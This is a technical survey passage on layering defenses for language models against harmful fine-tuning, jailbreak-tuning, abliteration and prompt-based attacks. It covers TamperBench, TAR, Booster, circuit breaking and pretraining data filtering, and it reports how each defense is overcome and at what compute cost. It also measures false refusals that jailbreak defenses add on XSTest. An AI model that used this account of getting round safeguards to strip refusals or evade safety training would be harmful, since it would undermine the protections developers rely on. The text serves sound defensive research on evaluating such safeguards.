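Defenses that do not weaken each other can still make a model less useful. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on the customer's task from 20% to 60%, and either of two defenses, used alone, preserves three quarters of that gain. If their losses compound, using both preserves nine sixteenths of the gain, and the model reaches 42.5%.

Adding a defense can lower accuracy while providing little extra protection. In Entesari and Fazlyab's GSM8K test on Qwen-3.5-4B, adding Antibody's alignment stage to constrained fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 26.7% to 19.8% but barely changed the harmful score. Adding Vaccine to Booster, by contrast, lowered accuracy very little. An added defense may also bring no benefit, as happened with the false documents in an experiment on filtered pretraining data covered later.

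Duddu and colleagues found no reliable way to predict a model's accuracy under combined defenses from the accuracy it loses under each defense alone. They expect the training times and response delays of the individual defenses to simply add up.

False refusals are harder to notice because the measured rate depends on which harmless prompts a provider tests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses against harmful prompting, Self-Reminder and RPO, led to refusals of fewer than 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests, they raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively. If neither defense affected the other, using both would add between 16 and 24 points, depending on how much their false refusals overlapped.

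*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found more false refusals on XSTest than on ordinary conversations. Self-Paraphrase, a defense that rewords the prompt, caused few false refusals but was less effective at blocking unsafe requests. The drawbacks of adding a second defense may depend on how it works. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes defenses that make a model refuse more of everything from those that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining two defenses of the first kind seems especially likely to add false refusals.

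Harmful scores alone can make a combination of defenses look better than it is, and Akram and colleagues warn that a single number can also hide a trade-off between refusals and content safety. A fairer test would strengthen the best single defense until it reduced accuracy as much, and caused as many false refusals, as the combination. If the combination still had a lower harmful score, the second defense would be adding protection that a stronger setting of the first could not.

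## Open-weight defenses under tuned attacks (TamperBench)

When a model's weights are open, a stack consists mainly of alignment-stage defenses, and the attacker chooses the training settings. Tests of Vaccine, Booster and similar defenses usually fix most of these settings in advance, which can make a defense look stronger than it is.

Suppose a defense withstands 39 of 40 plausible combinations of learning rate and training length. A researcher who tests one at random has a 97.5% chance of concluding that the defense works, but an attacker who tries all 40 will get past it.

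*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team retested two open-weight defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Changing the random seed, the data or the learning-rate schedule was enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, designers of defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but outside testers found that the best defenses lasted several hundred.

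Defenses are also hard to compare with one another. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defenses and found that over 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

### How TamperBench searches for the best attack

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the 2026 KDD data-mining conference, runs the same set of attacks against every model and tunes most of the attacks separately for each one. It covers 21 open-weight models, some of which came with a defense from their publishers. The nine attacks are full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, multilingual fine-tuning, three forms of jailbreak-tuning (backdoor, style modulation and competing objectives), and an embedding attack.

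For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the procedure is:

1. A search program proposes training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using the results so far to choose the next ones.
2. TamperBench trains the model with those settings, then measures how harmful and how capable it is.
3. After 40 trials, it discards those that cost the model more than 10% of its general ability and reports the highest harm score among the rest.

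The embedding attack runs with fixed settings because each run takes so much computing.

The harm score here is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. A judge model rates whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. A weak model can therefore score lower because its harmful answers are poor, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were harmful. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although they refused about equally often.

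#### Why the search limits lost utility

Without step 3, the search could pick an attack that severely damages the model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 59% before the attack. Such a model complies with harmful requests but gives little competent help.

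The limit also gives fair credit to self-destruct defenses, which are designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Such a defense succeeds if the attacker ends up with a harmful but incompetent model.

Some attacks will pass or fail the limit by luck, because TamperBench uses only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, sampling error alone is about four percentage points.

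### Single defenses under the full search

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but the other harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. A defense that stopped only the most damaging attack would add little protection, because the attacker could switch to the next one.

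None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, although the University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls them all leading models. In preliminary tests on two larger undefended models, Hossain and colleagues found no sign that size helps. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

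Hossain and colleagues also applied seven alignment-stage defenses to three models, using the settings from each defense's own paper. Four of them hardly mattered on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B:

- Booster
- CRL, which groups the model's internal representations of harmful prompts together
- RSN-Tune, which trains only neurons linked to safety
- SDD, a self-destruction defense that teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text

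With each of these, the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data, did worse because they lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy on the two Llama models from around 0.4 to below 0.1. The average harm score for those models after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Faulty reimplementations of the defenses could produce the same result. This is hard to rule out for RSN-Tune, because neither the reimplementation nor the original code showed a benefit in the team's checks. The reimplementation of Booster evidently works, since it lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-2-7B under a LoRA attack. Booster's failure in the main test therefore probably comes from the stronger attacks or the newer models.

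### TAR and its cost

TAR was the only one of the seven to show even a small benefit without ruining the model in this comparison. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as adversarial training against simulated tampering. Booster simulates one harmful step, whereas TAR simulates several. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write its objective for refusals as

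average over simulated attacks of *L*(attack(θ)) + λ *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights that a simulated attack produces from the current weights θ, and *L* is high when the attacked model is more likely to give a harmful answer than to refuse. *R* is a penalty that helps preserve the model's ordinary ability. It rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its internal representations of that text move away from the original ones. Each training step attacks a temporary copy of the model, measures *L* on the copy, and updates the real weights so that the next attack should do less damage.

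Hossain and colleagues trained their own version of TAR. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. They also tested a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that TAR's designers had published. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of requests instead of 10%.

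But the published model was much less capable even before any attack. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 without TAR. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the model often wrote out an answer instead of giving its letter, but a more lenient grader raised the accuracy only to 0.24.

The 10% limit doesn't reveal this loss because it compares each model with its own ability before the attack, so an attack on the published TAR model only had to keep accuracy near 0.18. Anyone choosing a defense with such a benchmark should therefore check the defended model's starting accuracy as well as its harm score. An attacker could also ignore a defended model this weak and use an undefended one.

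### Weak and strong attacks

Several of these defenses were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a reduced version of LoRA fine-tuning with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At the benchmark's batch size of 16, that is at most about 20 harmful examples among 1,000. This is closer to a poisoned dataset uploaded to a hosted fine-tuning service than to what someone with the weights could do.

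TamperBench first found the most effective weak attack on each undefended model, then tuned the settings of Booster and another version of TAR against that attack. Finally, it searched again for the most effective weak and strong attacks on the tuned models, so that the attacker could respond to the defense.

Under the weak attack, tuning the defenses sometimes helped a lot. It lowered Booster's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains were smaller for Booster on the Llama-3-8B base model (0.56 to 0.41) and TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.39 to 0.22). Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. Under the strong attack, however, every combination of model and defense scored 0.82 or more, tuned or not.

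This largely explains why results are better in hosted settings than in TamperBench. Booster can work well when there is little harmful data and the training run is short, which a provider can enforce but a publisher of open weights can't.

### What the results imply for stacks

TamperBench tested defenses one at a time, so it does not show that stacks fail, but its results imply that stacking would add little protection against strong attacks if the defenses merely acted independently. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.79 with TAR and at least 0.81 with Booster, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. The multiplicative baseline for the two is at best 0.79 × 0.81 / 0.85, or about 0.75. Even if CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD each lowered the undefended score by as much as 0.04, the baseline for all five would be about 0.65.

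Under the weak attack on Qwen3-8B, a second defense can add little because tuned Booster alone leaves only 0.07. A second defense could help more in intermediate cases such as the Llama-3-8B base model, where tuned Booster left 0.41 under the weak attack. Halving that would bring it to about 0.2.

The baseline could also underestimate a stack's protection, because TamperBench tunes the attack to each defense separately, and the settings that defeat TAR may not defeat Booster. Testing this would require a new search for attack settings against the combined model.

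#### Training length as a common cause

Other experiments suggest that one attack can often defeat several defenses because the defenses share a weakness to long training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared TAR, RepNoise and their own defense, BECON, on Llama-2-7B against an attack that used only harmful data. The table shows the harmful scores.

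| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

RepNoise and BECON fail at different points, so combining them might work better than either alone at around 20 passes. By 100 passes, all three defenses score about the same.

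BECON combines two protections in one alignment run. One is a flatness penalty much like Booster's. The other raises the condition number κ of the harmful loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A high κ slows training because steps small enough for the high-curvature direction make little progress along the low-curvature one.

In a hosted test on GSM8K with a poison ratio of 0.2, the harmful score was 23.9% with neither part, 20.1% with the higher κ, 10.4% with the flatness penalty and 3.7% with both. The combined score is below the multiplicative baseline of 8.7%, so the two parts reinforced each other. The same combination failed under long training on open weights, which shows that protections that reinforce each other against a mild attack can still fail together against a severe one.

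The theory behind κ suggests why. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, a standard bound on the squared distance to the attacker's goal is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at every step. If κ is 100, the bound falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. Language models don't have such simple losses, but Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

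Zloczower and colleagues find this weakness in 15 defenses. Each prepares the model for a limited attacker, for example by assuming a small perturbation or a short simulated attack. Combining defenses with different assumptions may help for a while, but attackers don't have to keep to any of those assumptions once the model is released.

### A later test of combined defenses

Kuo and colleagues did test combined defenses for open-weight models, against both fine-tuning and abliteration, an attack that removes refusals without fine-tuning. Their own defense, ART, trains the model against simulated abliteration. They added it to TAR and to SEAM, a self-destruction defense. The table gives the harmfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the higher of the two in the last column.

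| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Against fine-tuning, TAR with ART scored 43.0%, below the multiplicative baseline of 50.5%, even though ART had no effect by itself. Against abliteration, neither stack improved on ART alone, and adding SEAM made the score 13 points worse. The pattern was similar on a small Gemma model under abliteration, where ART scored 49% alone, 55% with TAR and 64% with SEAM. The earlier defense seems to interfere with ART, although the two-point difference for TAR on Llama is small enough that it could be chance.

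In the last column, an attacker who can choose between the two attacks reaches 76.8% against ART, the better single defense by this measure, but only 67.0% against TAR with ART. TAR and ART each defend against the attack that the other handles badly, so combining them improves the worst case, even though the pair doesn't beat ART under abliteration. Combining SEAM with ART doesn't have this benefit, because SEAM barely reduces the fine-tuning score.

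A worst case of 67.0% is still poor protection, and an attacker could also use both attacks on the same model. TAR reduced the model's general capability here too, lowering accuracy on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, from 68.0% to 47.4%.

### Could a stack still raise the attacker's cost?

A stack that eventually fails may still deter some attackers by making an attack take more effort. TamperBench can't show whether this happens, because it reports the best attack within a fixed search and not the effort needed to reach a given level of harm.

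Zloczower and colleagues come closer with what they call cost curves. They attacked six defenses on four models at three learning rates, training for 3,375 steps and measuring harm and ability at 21 points. All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harm might rise a little even under a successful defense, so this result alone doesn't show that the defenses failed. But in most runs, harm rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as for the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the StrongREJECT scale, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

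One defense, VAA, did keep the harm score of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model handles worst. However, the defended model's general ability score was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Each run used one random seed, and none tested a combination of defenses.

To show that a stack forces attackers to use more computing, researchers would need such curves for the undefended model, each defense alone and the combination. They would also need to search for the successful attack on each that requires the least computing. A delay at one learning rate could disappear at another, as it did for BECON, whose harmful score was 1.0% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but 54.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Raising the learning rate requires no extra computing per step.

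Results should be reported as the effort an attack takes, such as the number of training steps needed to reach a harm score of 0.5 while keeping 90% of the undefended model's ability. The total should also include the number of failed trials. *TamperTest*, a testing framework that tracks safety and ability throughout an attack, condenses resistance into a single integral. This makes models easier to compare, but a defense that holds for a long time and then collapses can score about the same as one that is moderately weak from the start.

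Even a real increase in the attacker's cost might not matter much. Undoing Llama 2-Chat's safety training would still cost less than $2,000 after a tenfold increase, and only one person has to pay, because whoever succeeds can publish the altered weights. Combined defenses that protect refusals would have to raise the cost far more than tenfold to keep a harmful version out of circulation.

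## Pretraining data filtering combined with circuit breaking

The defenses in the earlier experiments all start from a model that has already learned from harmful text. A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave out some of that text, so that anyone who removes the refusals gets a model with less knowledge of harmful subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with dual-use biology, knowledge that is useful both for medicine and for building biological weapons. They then added circuit breaking, which alters the finished model, and compared the two defenses alone and together against several kinds of attack.

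### How the two defenses work

The filter has two stages. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. The others go to a classifier, a smaller language model that estimates whether the document really is about the unwanted subject. About 92% of documents pass the first stage, so the slower classifier processes only about 8%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

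The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in two test sets, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer can accept losing these or use the classifier to recover some of them. The study's strong filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same for the main data but used the classifier in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. In that phase it removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter.

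Circuit breaking needs two collections of text, one harmful and one harmless. The developer adds small LoRA adapters to several layers and trains them to change the model's activations on the harmful text only. If *h* is a layer's original activation and *h*′ the new one, a simple form of the objective is to minimize

‖*h*′ − *h*‖ on harmless text + max(0, cos(*h*′, *h*)) on harmful text

The first part keeps the processing of harmless text unchanged. The second part reaches zero when the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. For example, if a harmful sentence used to produce the activation (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would bring the second part to zero, because the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. Later layers that relied on the original direction then receive no signal along it.

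O'Brien and colleagues also tested adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking. Before each update, this method searches for a disturbance of the model's internal activations that brings out the unwanted answers, then trains the model to avoid those answers despite the disturbance. Vaccine also trains against disturbed activations, but it calculates the disturbance in one step instead of the four used here. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference overall, although it helped against some prompt-based attacks.

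### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Circuit breaking leaves the original weights in place and adds a correction to them. An attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to undo the correction, not teach the model any biology. Harmless training could also undo it by accident, since it too changes how activations pass through the model.

An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model has to supply the missing facts, which takes suitable data and probably many more steps. However, the model can still use those facts if they are in the prompt. Circuit breaking may disrupt this use because it acts on activations regardless of where the information came from. The two defenses should therefore fail under different conditions.

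Research on unlearning supports the first half of this argument. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, unlearning lowered image classifiers' accuracy on selected examples to around 50%. Further training on only other images brought it back to nearly 100%. Classifiers that had never seen the selected examples stayed at 50% after the same training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast with text from the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning on part of the text undid the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps, while a model trained without the books learned the text more gradually.

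### The models and the tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they used a little of the remaining data twice to reach that total.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of four-option questions about proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but not itself considered dangerous. A model can score well on the original benchmark without knowing the material, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. A second test, with 1,076 questions, left the options out of the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on either test.

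| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The filtered model may have kept some real knowledge, or it may have found shortcuts that the researchers had missed. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a stronger model.

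For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran it four times per model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The longest comparable attack in their review of earlier work ran for 3,000 steps. However, all four runs used the same learning rate, while TamperBench searches for the most damaging settings for each model.

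### What each defense resisted

The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning best. Their scores could still improve, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes them as remaining well below the unfiltered model's. By the study's estimate, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defenses applied after pretraining.

Circuit breaking had done well in earlier benchmarks of tamper resistance, but even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles made it ineffective. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking without noticing, but would be unlikely to restore the filtered knowledge.

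The result was the opposite when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but after circuit breaking they often failed to answer even with it.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fine-tuning on threat-related papers | Strong resistance | Weak resistance | At most slightly better than filtering |
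| Relevant information in the prompt | No resistance | Resistance | Resistance |
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance | Most resistance |
| Direct changes to internal activations | Better when options were hidden | Better on multiple choice | Better than either alone |
| Fine-tuning, then information in the prompt | No resistance | No resistance | No resistance |

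The small gain against fine-tuning is consistent with a short period of training undoing circuit breaking. The attacker would then spend most of the 10,000 steps on a model protected only by filtering. Reversing the order of the two defenses isn't an option, because filtering has to happen before pretraining.

On the two middle attacks, where the combination did best, the defenses may reinforce each other. Checking this against the multiplicative baseline requires first subtracting the 25% that a model scores by guessing. Suppose the scores are 43% without a defense, 35% with filtering and 30% with circuit breaking. These are 18, 10 and 5 points above guessing, so the baseline is 25 + 10 × 5 / 18, or about 28%. The same calculation on the raw scores would give a baseline of 24%, which is below the guessing score.

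### Covering more attacks or multiplying protection

Most of the benefit in this experiment came from coverage, meaning that each defense resisted an attack that the other didn't. This is different from two defenses multiplying their protection against the same attack, and it doesn't require their failures to be independent.

The next table gives a simplified example with invented harmful scores. In this example, filtering works only against fine-tuning, and circuit breaking works only against information in the prompt.

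| Defense | Fine-tuning | Information in prompt | Average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Filtering | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Circuit breaking | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Against either attack, the combination does no better than the better single defense. It matches the multiplicative baseline of 20 × 80 / 80 = 20%, because the other defense doesn't help against that attack. But an attacker who can choose between the attacks gets 80% against either defense alone and only 20% against the two combined. Combining TAR and ART improved the worst case in the same way, though it did no better than ART alone against the attack ART was designed for.

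Averages can hide this difference. Neither defense made the other more effective, but in the average column they appear to reinforce each other strongly, because the combined score of 20% is below the multiplicative baseline of 50 × 50 / 80, or about 31%. Researchers who test several attacks should therefore calculate the baseline separately for each one before concluding that two defenses work better together.

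The combination also fails to cover both attacks if the attacker uses them in sequence. In the real experiment, fine-tuning removed circuit breaking's protection, and information in the prompt then got around the filter. None of the models withstood this sequence. If the defenses had multiplied their protection against fine-tuning, circuit breaking would have survived the first step, and the second would have been harder.

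How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to a search tool could use it without the model, so the model may add little. The model could still help someone who has found a paper but can't understand it. They also see an advantage in the filter's weakness for hosted services, because a provider could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users.

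### A third layer that failed

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a filtered model false biology would protect it further. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two altered versions of the threat-related papers. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced most of the content with muddled high-school cell biology. They added these documents to the final phase of training.

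The false documents slightly slowed learning during fine-tuning attacks, but only on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests, they didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores. They can't directly teach correct facts, but they may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. The researchers also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent false account.

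The false documents work against filtering, although the two layers sound independent, because the documents bring back the vocabulary of a subject that filtering keeps out of the training data. A better set of documents or a test that is harder to guess might avoid the problem, but the experiment's results don't support adding this layer in its current form.

### How much a second layer raises the attacker's cost

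Later studies used smaller models and measured more directly how much fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them.

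Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, document filtering left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Token removal reduced it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Token removal also did less damage to performance in biology, a related subject.

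Filtering's advantage over unlearning was less consistent. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet found that this outperformed other defenses by a factor of more than ten. The studies differ in subject, model size and measure, so neither figure is a general estimate. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that undid each defense fastest, which makes their smaller figure more relevant to a determined attacker.

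In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured what a second defense adds to document filtering. They tested RMU, applied to the filtered model after training, and suppression during pretraining. In suppression, every 50 ordinary training steps are followed by one step that lowers the probability the model assigns to medical documents from the filtered-out data. The filter has already identified these documents, so they can serve as examples of what the model should not learn.

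The table shows how many medical tokens an attacker needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's level, as a multiple of the number needed with filtering alone.

| Parameters | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 20.4 |

RMU and circuit breaking both disturb representations in a model that has already been trained, and neither made filtered models much more resistant to fine-tuning. Suppression during pretraining helped much more, and its advantage grew with model size. So when a second defense is applied may matter more here than how different it looks from the first.

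Even so, the attacks were short. At the largest size, undoing filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens, and undoing filtering with suppression took 2.09 million, which is 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi found that every defense eventually failed. They didn't apply RMU to an unfiltered model, so it is unclear whether undoing RMU by itself would take more or fewer tokens than the extra 0.05 million needed to undo the combination.

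Their findings may also help explain the results with false documents. Suppression only makes the unwanted text less likely, without specifying what should replace it. Six other objectives, including several that specified a replacement prediction, gave a worse balance between resistance and general ability than suppression did. The false documents also supplied a detailed replacement, although no one has compared them with suppression in one experiment.

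#### When the missing data are easy to get

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested models with up to 3 billion parameters. As with medical text, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored nearly all the lost performance, with at most about $80 of computing.

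Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They treat such a run as enough to restore the lost performance, which is a stronger claim than O'Brien and colleagues make. Either way, the cost of computing is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to find, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering would protect best where the missing knowledge is scarce or takes expertise to assemble, and much less where anyone can download it.

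#### A retest of the original models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned the published models from *Deep Ignorance* again, this time on the benchmark questions themselves. After 293 updates, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly and the strongly filtered model 58.5%. A change to the attack that took little extra compute raised the filtered model's score to 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been pretrained on all the data.

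On new questions, the filtered model still scored lower under the improved attack, at 54.0% against 60.0% for the unfiltered model. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points, so this gap could be chance. The unfiltered model was trained with the unmodified attack, and it might also have learned faster with a change of its own. Fine-tuning for 293 updates on quiz questions is also a different test from fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The retest shows that part of filtering's apparent advantage can depend on how the attacker prepares the fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

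Rosati and colleagues also prove that missing information alone can't guarantee slow learning. In their simplest example, a model multiplies its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight *a*. The correct answer is always *x*. With *a* = 0, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is (*a* − 1)²/2, so its gradient at zero is −1, and one step of size 1 moves the weight to *a* = 1, which makes every answer correct. A large language model is far more complicated, but it may have learned enough from permitted text to pick up a forbidden subject quickly.

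### Knowledge and behavior

Filtering biology out of the training data doesn't teach a model to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning can still make a filtered model comply with every request, but the model will answer some of them badly. A harmful score that only counts compliance could therefore miss the benefit of filtering entirely. A measure such as StrongREJECT, which also rates how specific and convincing the answers are, should capture some of it.

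Filtering is less promising when the unwanted behavior requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. That model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking was effective on these models. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or compliant from almost anywhere in it.

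Rathi and Radford also suggest why filtering might make later safety training harder. To refuse toxic requests, a model has to recognize toxicity, which depends on how ordinary words are used, whereas a model without any medical training only has to notice unfamiliar terms to refuse medical requests. In their experiment, models were trained to refuse medical questions after pretraining. The model with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests, but the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A developer who plans to add refusal training should therefore test it on the filtered model, because a filter can remove the right knowledge and still interfere with that training.

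Filtering can also add little to a defense that shapes behavior directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on artificial documents in which AI systems behave well. Removing other text about AI from the training data helped only slightly more, and this gain shrank after standard post-training.

Skills with both harmful and legitimate uses fall between facts and general tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of hacking, which is closely tied to defending computer systems. It leaves open how well filtering can separate the two, and whether a model could develop a dangerous ability from data that a filter had correctly approved as harmless.
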